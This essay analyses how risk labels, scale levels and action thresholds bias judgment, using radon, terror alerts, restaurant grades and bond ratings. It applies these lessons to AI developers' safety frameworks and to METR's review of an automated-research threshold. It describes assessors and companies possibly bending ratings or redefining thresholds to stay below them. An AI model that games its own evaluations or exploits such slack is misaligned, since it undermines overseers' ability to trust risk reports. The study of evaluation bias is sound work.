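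A reader who knows only that an AI model is rated "High" is in the same position as those who read the sentence. If they too think of the worst case the level allows, they will overestimate the danger of most High models. That caution might be sensible when the possible harm is severe, but it would make the level a poor guide to how dangerous the average High model is.

Timmons and Lunn tested the effect of adding a risk category in an experiment with 1,700 adults in Ireland. Each participant looked up their own area on a map of radon risk. Some maps had two levels, "high" and "lower", and others had a "moderate" level between them. About a third of the participants lived in areas where the middle level applied, with roughly 10% of homes likely to have too much radon. These participants judged their risk to be greater when the map called it "moderate" than when the map had only two levels.

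People whose areas were labelled "moderate" had good reason to change their minds. On the two-level map, they had the same label as people in areas where only 5% of homes were likely to be affected, so "moderate" gave them new information. Adding a middle level did not change how people in high-risk areas saw their risk, and their label was the same on both maps.

With radon, the other levels on the scale did not change how extreme "high" sounded. If the same holds for AI frameworks, Google DeepMind's new level for biological threats may do little to change what readers think of a model at the Critical level above it, though it should change what they think of models that now fall in the new level. However, householders could connect "high" with something concrete, and half of the experimental maps also gave the share of homes affected. A reader who knows only an AI model's label might pay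 more attention to the other labels on the scale.

The position of a result on the page can have a stronger influence. In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) asked homeowners in New Jersey to imagine a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes, shown on a *risk ladder*, a vertical scale with the lowest exposures at the bottom. The ladders covered different ranges, so the same level appeared a quarter of the way up for some people and three-quarters of the way up for others. People who saw it higher up felt more threatened, and the change in position had about as much effect as doubling the actual risk.

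In the Irish maps, "high" was the top level whether or not the map had another level below it, but in the ladder experiments the same result moved from near the bottom of the ladder to near the top. Adding a level above "Critical" might therefore do more to make it sound mild than adding one below would do to make it sound severe. No one seems to have tested this with named levels.

### What an official action level does to concern

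The most important line on a radon scale is the *action level*, the concentration at which officials recommend that people fix their homes. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets it at 4 picocuries per litre of air. The action level closely resembles an AI threshold because both mark a point on a continuous scale at which someone should act.

Weinstein, Sandman and colleagues studied lines marking an action level for the EPA in 1989 and 1991. *How Location and an Action Standard on a Risk Ladder Affect Perceived Risk* (Baker, 1995) summarises their work. In the first round, they compared seven ways of explaining a test result for radon or asbestos, four of which included an action level. Including one made people's intentions more likely to match the official recommendation. In the second round, adding a ladder that showed the full range of exposures slightly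 weakened the action level's effect on how threatened people felt.

Baker then varied the position of the action level. He asked 78 US Air Force staff to imagine that a fictitious mineral, "fibronite", had contaminated their homes, and gave them all the same test result. A third saw a ladder with no action level, a third saw one with the action level just above their result, and the rest saw one with the action level just below it. Four questions about likelihood, seriousness, concern and fear gave each person a threat score between 4 and 23.

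| Where the action level was | Average threat score | Result low on the ladder | Result high on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| Just above the person's result | 12.8 | 11.9 | 13.7 |
| Just below the person's result | 13.8 | 11.5 | 16.1 |

The clearest effect of showing an action level was to reassure people who learned that they were just under it. They scored three points lower than people who saw no action level. People who learned that they were over it did not feel more threatened than people who saw no action level, and their average score was lower, though not significantly so.

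The most important comparison for a boundary effect is between people just over the line and people just under it, and these two groups differed by only one point. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost three points in the observed direction to about one point in the opposite direction. The experiment was too small to show whether crossing the line matters, and the separate figures for low and high positions come from only 13 people each.

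People can learn from an action level what experts consider tolerable, so it is not in itself a bias to be reassured by a reading below it. But radon at 3.9 picocuries is almost as dangerous as radon at 4.1, and the EPA advised people in its guide to consider fixing their homes at levels between 2 and 4.

If readers of AI reports respond as Baker's participants did, the greater danger may be false reassurance just below a threshold. A board that learns that a model falls just short of "High" may relax more than the test results justify, particularly if the same results would have worried it without a label. Discussions of "High" and "Critical" tend to focus instead on whether the words will cause alarm. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are roughly equivalent to the EPA's advice for levels between 2 and 4.

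### Separating the line from the advice

None of the radon experiments can show how much of the effect came from the line and how much from the recommendation. *The effect of bright lines in environmental risk communication* comes close to separating the two. It used two versions of a computer-assisted interview, both with the same radon levels, estimated cancer cases and comparisons with other health risks. Only one version included the EPA's advice to act above 4 picocuries. People then answered questions, including what they would advise a neighbour whose home was above or below that level.

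Removing the advice also removes the line, so a study of people who read AI safety evaluations would need a third group to separate the effects of the two. All the readers could see a model's full test results. One group would see nothing else, another would also see a line drawn at random by a computer, and the third would see the same line presented as a company's real threshold, with the safeguards it triggers. Half of each group could see a coloured chart and the other half a grey one. If the random line had as strong an effect as the one in Wang's cupcake experiment, about 85 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were half as strong, the study would need about 340 per group for the same chance.

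The study would also need to ask separately how dangerous the model is and what safeguards it needs, because a company's real threshold should affect answers about safeguards much more than answers about danger.

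## Field evidence from alert scales, regulators and ratings

Participants in experiments seldom lose anything by choosing the wrong level, but an official who sets a national terror alert could lose a career over it, and a restaurant inspector has to face the owner of a kitchen that fails. Ratings in real use often cluster at one level or just on one side of a threshold. Assessors may misjudge the risk (a bias), they may judge it correctly but report something more convenient (a response to incentives), or the risks may really be concentrated there.

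To separate bias from incentive, researchers need a case in which either the rating scale or the consequences of a rating changed while the other stayed the same. Officials in Los Angeles and Las Vegas changed how much some restaurant violations counted but kept the letter grades. The bond rater Moody's split its grades more finely when the borrowers' risks had not changed. Industrial risk matrices, the US terror alert and the clean-up of hazardous waste sites offer no such comparison, so the evidence from them is more open to dispute.

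### Likelihood ratings that gather in the middle

Engineers on large projects often use a five-by-five risk matrix, rating likelihood and consequence each from 1 to 5. Smith (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, tested whether such ratings from industry showed the distortions predicted by *prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky developed from experiments on risky choices. Under this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, so likelihood ratings should shift toward the middle of the scale. People also feel losses strongly, so engineers might rate consequences too high.

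Smith used linear regression, fitted normal distributions and Bayesian analysis, and reported evidence of both patterns, along with a diagonal bias in where engineers placed risks on the matrix. But the matrix records only the engineers' judgments, so without a separate measure of how likely each risk was, we can't tell how large the errors were, or whether they were errors at all.

Correct ratings could produce the same pattern. Suppose a project has 100 risks, 20 at each likelihood level. The team doesn't record half of the least likely ones, and it fixes half of the most likely ones before anyone fills in the matrix. The matrix then shows 10, 20, 20, 20 and 10 risks, with 75% in the middle three levels instead of 60%. If the team records unlikely risks only when they are serious, the average consequence also rises.

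Incentives explain this pattern less well. In his thesis, *Cognitive biases in risk management*, Siefert (2007), an engineer in industry, argues that many engineers don't want to admit risks because risks seem to reflect badly on their designs, and that many managers don't want to bring bad news to customers. He saw little reason to hide risks at his company, yet many colleagues still gave only the barest information and put it in the best light. Such softening would lower high likelihood ratings but wouldn't raise low ones. It should also make consequences look milder, whereas Smith found the opposite.

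Comparing ratings with outcomes could help show whether engineers pull their ratings toward the middle. If they do, risks rated 2 should happen less often than the definition of 2 implies, and risks rated 4 more often. AI companies could make this comparison only for smaller predictions, such as whether a new model will pass a particular hacking test.

### A terror alert that never went below yellow

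From 2002 to 2011, the US government used five colours to tell the public how great the danger of a terrorist attack was.

| Colour | Meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Never |
| Blue | Guarded | Never |
| Yellow | Elevated | The starting level, and the usual one afterwards |
| Orange | High | Raised from yellow seven times by 2006 |
| Red | Severe | Once, in August 2006, for flights from the United Kingdom |

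The counts for orange and red come from the Congressional Research Service and include one rise to orange in July 2005 that covered only mass transit. The first rise came just before the anniversary of the September 11 attacks and lasted two weeks, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System*.

A level that rarely changes tells people little that is new. "Elevated" also suggests a normal level below it, and in practice there wasn't one. In 2009 a task force reviewed the system for the homeland security secretary. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes its conclusion that the public was at best indifferent and at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence in the system". This was the panel's opinion, not a measurement of how people behaved. In a passage that Security Debrief reproduces, the task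 force also described the cost of overly broad alerts and the scepticism they caused as a substantial problem. It wanted officials to name the place or industry at risk.

Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) reported that the task force proposed three levels, with "guarded" as the normal one, but that its members disagreed about whether to keep the colours. The task force wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways," as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*, and wanted officials to lower any raised alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.

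The government went further and cut the scale to two levels in 2011, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a specific one. In December 2015 it added a third, the "bulletin", for general trends and developments that met neither definition, according to ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015), a notice for officials who oversee drinking water. Unused lower levels may therefore be more useful than they look, including those that OpenAI dropped.

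Blame avoidance explains why the alert stayed at yellow, the middle colour of five, and it fits the record better than the preference for the middle option seen in the experiments. An official who lowers the alert a day before an attack will face far more criticism than one who leaves it too high for a year. That risk would keep officials from lowering the level, while the cost of extra security would keep them from leaving it at red. A preference for the middle should also have drawn raised alerts back to yellow, but aviation was at orange in September 2009, three years after the plot that had briefly taken it to red.

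The alert level may also have been right. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, thought the lower levels were "unlikely to be achieved", according to Deseret News' *Cut terror alerts to 3 levels, panel says*. If the danger never fell below "elevated", the problem was that the scale had two levels nobody would need.

AI companies have different incentives from the department that set the terror alert. The department did not pay most of the cost of responding to the alert, whereas an AI company bears the consequences of a high rating for its own model. A government agency that rated AI models would have incentives more like the department's. It may also be reasonable for AI risk levels not to fall, since new models are usually more capable than old ones. But once every leading model is rated "Critical", readers will learn as little from that word as they did from "elevated".

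### Clean-up decisions at hazardous waste sites

The EPA, which sets the US action level for radon, also uses thresholds in Superfund, its programme for cleaning up the worst hazardous waste sites in the United States. An estimated lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 normally calls for a clean-up, and officials have discretion when the risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

Whether a site crosses the EPA's clean-up threshold depends heavily on how the agency estimates the risk. *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, 1997) examined 141 sites and found that the agency's cautious assumptions gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average values did. With average values, more than 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the discretionary range. For example, a site with a risk of 1 in 100,000 on average assumptions is well inside that range,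 but multiplying the risk by 27 gives 2.7 in 10,000, which is above the threshold.

AI thresholds depend on similar choices, such as how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities and how much they allow for abilities they may have missed. OpenAI made a cautious judgment of this kind when it said it "cannot rule out" Critical. A reader who compares two companies' labels without knowing how cautious each company was could be off by much more than the few percentage points that partition dependence seems likely to cause.

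Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied the targets regulators set for how much risk could remain after cleanup at 130 Superfund sites. These targets depended largely on political factors and on biases in how regulators perceived risk. The biases were consistent with anchoring and with the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Regulators also made no distinction between current risks to actual residents and possible risks to people who might later live near a site.

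Costs and benefits seem to have mattered much less. *How costly is “clean”?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999), a related study of 150 sites, estimated that the clean-up at most of them would prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer, at a cost of more than $100 million per case. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* put the average cost of a clean-up at $27 million, which works out to $270 million per case at a site where the work prevents 0.1 cases.

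An article in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* objects that counting cancers misses other harms. Mining sites, for example, are among the most expensive to clean up, and the main concern there is often nervous system damage from lead. Some of the apparent biases might also be policy choices rather than mistakes, as when an agency counts future residents because it has decided to protect them.

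A regulator who accepts more remaining risk at a site that started out worse may have anchored on the starting figure, or may simply have found the last of the contamination too expensive to remove. The effect of availability is also hard to separate from that of politics. When a toxic site is in the news, regulators can easily call the danger to mind, but residents are also more likely to complain to their representatives. The study therefore makes it plausible that anchoring affects experienced regulators, but it can't show how much of their behaviour comes from anchoring and how much from pressure.

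### Restaurants that only just earn an A

Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles County start from 100 points and subtract some for each violation. Restaurants post the resulting letter grade in the window: A for 90 or more, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (Makofske, 2017) analysed 140,163 inspections of 44,516 restaurants between October 2014 and September 2016 and found that the most common score was 90, the lowest score that earns an A.

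Inspectors deduct a fixed number of points for most violations, but for eleven of them they deduct either 2 or 4, depending on severity. If a restaurant has already lost 8 points when the inspector finds one of these, deducting 2 leaves it with 90 and an A, while deducting 4 leaves it with 88 and a B. A restaurant that has lost only 5 points will score 93 or 91 and get an A either way.

Makofske found that restaurants were 28–40% more likely to get the smaller deduction when their letter grade was at stake. Differences in cleanliness should, if anything, have had the opposite effect, because cleaner restaurants should get the smaller deduction more often. The published version, *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020), reports that manipulation probably improved the grade in 27% of the inspections where the inspector's choice could affect it.

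Makofske gives several reasons to doubt that restaurants produced this pattern themselves by doing just enough to earn an A. The leniency appeared for all eleven violations, including poor hand washing, which is easy to avoid and to hide during an inspection. It also appeared among restaurants that only just earned a B, and few owners would aim for that. Of the 13,656 restaurants that got an A when either deduction was possible and the larger one would have lowered their grade, 68% did so only once in two years, but a restaurant that knew how to score exactly 90 should have done so more often.

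A 2017 change to the county's rules allowed a better test of incentives. A restaurant with two or more 4-point violations in an inspection now loses another 3 points. Take a restaurant that has lost 5 points, 4 of them for a single violation, and then commits one of the eleven flexible violations. Under the old rule, it would score 93 or 91, depending on whether the inspector deducted 2 or 4 points. Under the new rule, it scores 93 or 88, so the inspector's choice decides the grade. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, compared such cases with similar inspections in which the new rule did not affect the grade. The rule made inspectors 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when it affected the grade.

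Las Vegas provides a test in the other direction, because officials there stopped minor violations from affecting restaurants' grades. Restaurants in the area get an A if they have at most 10 penalty points. Each minor violation added one point until 2013, when officials stopped counting them toward the score but still required inspectors to record them. Makofske (2022), in *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, used the later inspections to estimate how many violations were missing from the earlier ones. When more serious violations had already added 8 to 10 points, inspectors had left out an estimated 38–39% of the minor ones. At exactly 10 points, where a single minor violation would have taken away the A, they had left out an estimated 90%.

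The cutoff between A and B was the same before and after 2013, so it can't explain the missing violations by itself. The 2013 change affected whether a minor violation could push a restaurant over the cutoff. These are therefore the clearest cases of incentives at work, although they can't show what the inspectors were thinking. Some may have knowingly recorded less than they saw, and others may have looked less carefully once an owner was about to lose an A.

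Inspection records from other cities also show bunching. New York began posting letter grades in July 2010, with an A for fewer than 14 penalty points. Before then, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. In the next year and a half, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14. In San Diego in November 2011, 703 restaurants had a score of 90, the lowest that earned an A, and only two had 89. Nearly every graded restaurant there had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the letter, although the underlying scores helped predict the result of the next inspection.

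In Los Angeles, Makofske found that the inspectors who responded most to the grade were generally the stricter ones. Others paid no attention to the grade but often chose the smaller deduction whatever the score, so inspectors who bend scores near a threshold are not necessarily the worst. Likewise, an AI company whose scores show no bunching near its thresholds may have accurate assessors, or assessors who are lenient with every model.

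AI assessors have stronger reasons to be lenient than restaurant inspectors, who don't work for the business they grade. But AI assessors also know that clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than giving a restaurant a generous A.

### Finer ratings for the same bonds

Moody's rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1982 it divided most of its letter grades into three, so that an A bond became A1, A2 or A3. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) studied what happened to prices. Moody's relabelled all the bonds at once, without advance notice, and the borrowers' risks had not changed, so investors saw the same risks sorted into finer grades.

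When a new rating was better than investors had expected, the company's debt rose in value and its shares fell. A worse rating than expected had the opposite effects. The company's total value did not change in either case.

The fall in share prices makes sense if investors had learned that the company was safer than they thought. Suppose a company owes 100. If it is risky, its assets will be worth either 60 or 160, with equal chances. Lenders get 60 or 100, which is 80 on average, and shareholders get nothing or 60, which is 30 on average. If the company is safe, its assets will be worth 90 or 130, again with equal chances. Lenders then get 90 or 100, which is 95 on average, and shareholders get nothing or 30, which is 15 on average. The company is worth 110 on average in both cases, but discovering that it is safe moves 15 from the shareholders to the lenders.

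A preference for bonds with better labels could have raised the price of the debt, but it wouldn't explain why the shares fell. The finer ratings therefore seem to have given investors information that the old letter ratings didn't show. Some bias is still possible, because investors who overreacted to the new labels would have moved prices in the same directions, only further. If they did, prices should have drifted back later.

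Rules about ratings could also affect prices, since some investors are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade. But the 1982 change left the most important of these cutoffs, between Baa and Ba, in place. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) avoid this problem in *The Value of Ratings* by studying the first bond ratings, which John Moody published in 1909, when no regulations depended on them. Public information could largely explain the ratings. Even so, when a rating was lower than a bond's price had implied, the bond's yield rose, meaning investors demanded a higher return for holding it.

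These investors might have been overreacting to a letter that told them little new, or they might have found it useful because few of them had time to study every railway's accounts. *The Value of Ratings* also found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed substantially for the rated bonds. This gives some support to the second explanation, because it suggests that traders were less worried about dealing with someone better informed.

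Bond investors lose money if they misread a rating, and they can compare it with a market price. A regulator who reads that a model is rated "High" has no such price and may wait years to find out whether the rating was right. The bond market's response to finer ratings is therefore a reason to think that readers of AI safety evaluations could learn from more levels, but not that they would interpret them as well as investors do.

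### Looking for similar patterns in AI evaluations

Researchers could see bunching in restaurant scores because they had thousands of them. An AI company assigns levels to too few models for bunching to be visible. However, a single evaluation can involve hundreds of transcripts (records of what a model did), and graders have to decide whether a partial success counts. A company could compare graders who see the model's running total and the threshold with graders who see only the transcripts.

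Suppose graders who don't know the total decide half of the ambiguous cases in a way that keeps the model below the threshold. If knowing the total made that decision 28% more likely, the low end of Makofske's range, the share would rise to 64%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 195 ambiguous transcripts in each group. More transcripts would be needed if only a few people graded them all, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. A third group could see the same total and a line with no consequences, as in the experiment on readers proposed earlier.

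To test how readers respond to finer levels, a company could follow Moody's example and split "High" into three for models it has already rated, without running new tests. Outside forecasters could estimate, before and after the split, each model's chance of causing a serious incident. Forecasters who had seen only the label should change their estimates, but those who had already seen all the results and the assessors' reasoning should hardly change theirs. If the better-informed group did change its estimates substantially, incentives would be an unlikely cause, since outside forecasters have little to gain from the model's release or delay.

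## The record of frontier AI companies and AI law

OpenAI and Anthropic have both redrawn their levels, and in August 2026 Anthropic changed one of its published ratings from "very low" to "low". Moody's changed only the labels when it relabelled its bonds, whereas the AI companies usually changed labels, definitions and consequences together, and their models were improving at the same time. None of these episodes has a control group, such as assessors who went on using the old scale. We can see from the record that a bias would fit what happened, and what else would fit, but we can't tell how large any bias was.

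### OpenAI drops its two lower levels

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four areas. Staff rated the risk twice, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
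|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| What they grade | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability |
| Areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | Adequate safeguards for any model at High or above |

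OpenAI's release rule would have produced a run of Medium ratings similar to one caused by a compromise effect, since Medium was in the middle of the old scale. The rule allowed the company to release only models rated Low or Medium after safeguards. By April 2025, OpenAI had published its findings for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. If it followed the rule, all of these were rated Low or Medium after safeguards. Engineers who start with a High model also have a good reason to stop adding safeguards once it reaches Medium, since further safeguards make the product less useful. Many ratings would then fall just below the release threshold even if no one misjudged a risk.

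The line between Low and Medium would better test whether assessors are drawn to the middle, because a model's release did not depend on it. Assessors with that tendency would have chosen Medium too often in close cases, while assessors who only wanted to release the model would have had no reason to prefer either rating. However, six systems and four areas give at most 24 ratings, and many of those were probably not close.

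Partition dependence predicts that dropping Low and Medium would make High or Critical seem more likely. OpenAI has since rated models High and Critical in cybersecurity, but those models were far more capable than any it had in 2023, which is enough to explain the ratings.

OpenAI has also changed its definition of Critical. In 2023, a model could qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". Nobody could test a model on all software. The current wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier to satisfy. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a broad goal. This criterion is nearly the same in both versions, so Astra might have been Critical under either. OpenAI could find out by giving the Astra results to two groups of outside experts, each with a different version of the definition.

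Comparing ratings from before and after the change could also mislead readers. Suppose that OpenAI had two equally dangerous models, one in 2024 and one in 2026, with equally good safeguards. It might have described the first as High before safeguards and Medium after them, and the second as High with adequate safeguards. A reader who remembered only "Medium" and "High", and didn't know that the ratings had changed meaning, would think that the risk had gone up, even without any psychological bias.

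OpenAI also changed its list of areas. It moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics. As with the fault trees, readers may now think less about these dangers. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. A danger can fail this test just because it is hard to measure, and in that case readers would be wrong to take its absence as reassurance.

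### Anthropic's safeguards for a threshold it might not have crossed

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. At first, an ASL could refer to a model as well as to its safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company limited the term to safeguards in October 2024. After that, a model could have ASL-3 safeguards without anyone having established that it needed them.

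Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In a post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that some models had clearly come close to its thresholds, but that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

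Biology was its main example. The models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, since making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends.

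Ordinary caution explains Anthropic's choice of ASL-3 better than the appeal of a compromise between ASL-2 and ASL-4 does. Unnecessary safeguards had what Anthropic called "reasonable costs", while missing safeguards could have contributed to a catastrophe. Nobody had worked out what ASL-4 would involve, so in practice the company was choosing between ASL-2 and ASL-3.

Anthropic declared ASL-3 even though incentives might have led it not to. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that it had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold. Crossing one would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The ASL-3 declaration doesn't show how the company would have behaved at a level with those requirements.

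On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard somewhat easier to meet. It decided that the standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, or against any insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for states. The company reasoned that the danger from biological misuse came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made it at a convenient time, when a model was near the threshold. To tell whether that influenced the decision, one would have to know what the company would have decided otherwise.

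Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but by February 2026 it had concluded that this had mostly not happened. If officials were prone to a strong boundary effect, the move to ASL-3 should have alarmed them more than the evidence justified. Their muted response is weak evidence against such an effect. Anthropic gives two other explanations for it: its own uncertainty weakened its public case, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

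Anthropic also came to doubt that danger divides into levels. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level in advance, saying that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might cross a threshold in biology long before it crossed one in AI research. Since February 2026 the company has recommended that, for future capabilities, developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't cause certain harms, because it found preset lists of controls "overly rigid".

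Without graded levels, readers can't be drawn to a middle level, and the number of levels can't distort their estimates. But they then have to judge the argument itself, and Anthropic concedes that people may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. Anthropic has also kept its capability thresholds, so boundary effects are still possible.

### The threshold for automated AI research

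One of those thresholds concerns AI that does the work of AI researchers. If each generation of models helped build the next one faster, progress could become too fast for anyone to make the new models safe. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition of this threshold.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress |
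| February 2026 | One threshold: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same threshold, with some substantive changes to how it is measured |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress |

When Anthropic merged thresholds in its policy in February 2026, it removed the one that models were going to reach first. Under the old policy, if a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. That month, the company was relying partly on a staff survey to judge how close its models were to the threshold. METR (2026) later found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

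The July revision settled what to do if AI speeds up research but something else slows it down. Suppose progress has been running at 10 points a year on some index, and would now have fallen to 5 because good ideas are getting harder to find, but AI tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but the rate is no higher than before. Anthropic decided this would not count. The rate must be double both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

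This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway process, which Anthropic says it is. The revision also made the threshold harder to cross, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for its next risk report. Both an assessor who wanted to stay below the threshold and one who had simply found a flaw in the definition would have welcomed the change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, predicts that a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a way round it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it technically hasn't.

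In the risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold and rated the risk from automated research "low", according to a news story on the trading platform Webull. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. On another test, its strongest internal model diagnosed 62.8% of a set of real problems that staff had solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. The remaining question was whether progress had doubled.

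METR then examined the same question with access to the company's private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed with the earlier assessment that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they disagreed about the threshold, because they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by then.

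On the same day, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The midpoint of that range on a ratio scale is 1.97. If the true figure is equally likely to be above or below that midpoint, the chance that it exceeds 2 is about one half, so readers could reasonably conclude either that the threshold had been crossed or that it had not.

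Early that week, Anthropic had written in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

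The official status therefore changed in about a week, while the models probably changed very little. A reader who already knew METR's findings but became much more worried on 10 November than on 9 November would be showing a boundary effect. Someone who didn't know about METR's work would have learned something important from the announcement.

None of the four biases easily explains the decision itself. METR's assessment is the most obvious cause. Incentives may also have mattered, but they didn't all favor the same decision. A company about to sell shares can face lawsuits for playing down a risk, and it may also want investors to hear that its research is accelerating. Crossing the threshold is less of a burden for Anthropic than it would have been under the old policy. The main new obligation is an outside review whenever a risk report covers models past the threshold and Anthropic has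 redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge its conclusions.

### What "double" means, and whether it is an anchor

"Double the rate of progress" is easy to misread. Anthropic measures progress partly by effective scaleup, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold scaleup. Someone might suppose that doubling the rate means an eighteenfold scaleup. Anthropic means two normal years' progress in one year, which is 9 × 9, or 81. In general, if progress runs at *s* times the normal rate:

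scaleup in one year = 9^*s*

With this baseline, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a 17-fold to 729-fold scaleup. The conversion is only a rough guide, because METR measured progress on an index of capabilities and not in these units, but it shows how much the word "double" can leave out. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Anthropic calls the threshold a "potential early warning" and describes the danger as a scaleup of 10^3 to 10^10 within a year. On the same baseline, that danger begins at just over three times the normal rate, slightly above the top of METR's range.

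Doubling progress is also different from doubling what each researcher gets done, because research takes computing power as well as researchers' time. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers' labour perhaps ten times as productive to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. A reader who sees "twelve times" in one source and "double" in another could easily think the sources disagree, when they are measuring different things.

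The threshold might also anchor estimates of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Anyone making such an estimate knows that the threshold is 2, and recent estimates have moved toward it. Mowshowitz lists an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for one Claude model about six weeks before METR's report, then about 1.7 for another, and about 1.9 once the calculation included models that Anthropic had not released. METR's estimate was about 2.

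Real acceleration would produce the same sequence. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding data to a calculation, which an anchor can influence less than it can a guess. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the team had adjusted too little from its own expectations, its estimate would have been too low. An anchor could still have influenced which index the analysts used, which months they chose as a baseline, or when they stopped checking for mistakes.

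Most of the evidence that would settle this is private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anchoring has more influence on judgments of ambiguous evidence, so the private part of the assessment would be the best place to look for it.

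An experiment could avoid the problem by using the public data. Researchers would give the same charts to two groups of forecasters and tell them that a coin toss had decided which threshold each group saw. One group would first say whether progress had reached 1.5 times the old rate, and the other whether it had reached 3 times. Everyone would then give a best estimate. If the evidence supports 1.9 and people move 80% of the way there from the number they have seen, the groups would average 1.82 and 2.12, on opposite sides of Anthropic's line. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 45 forecasters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

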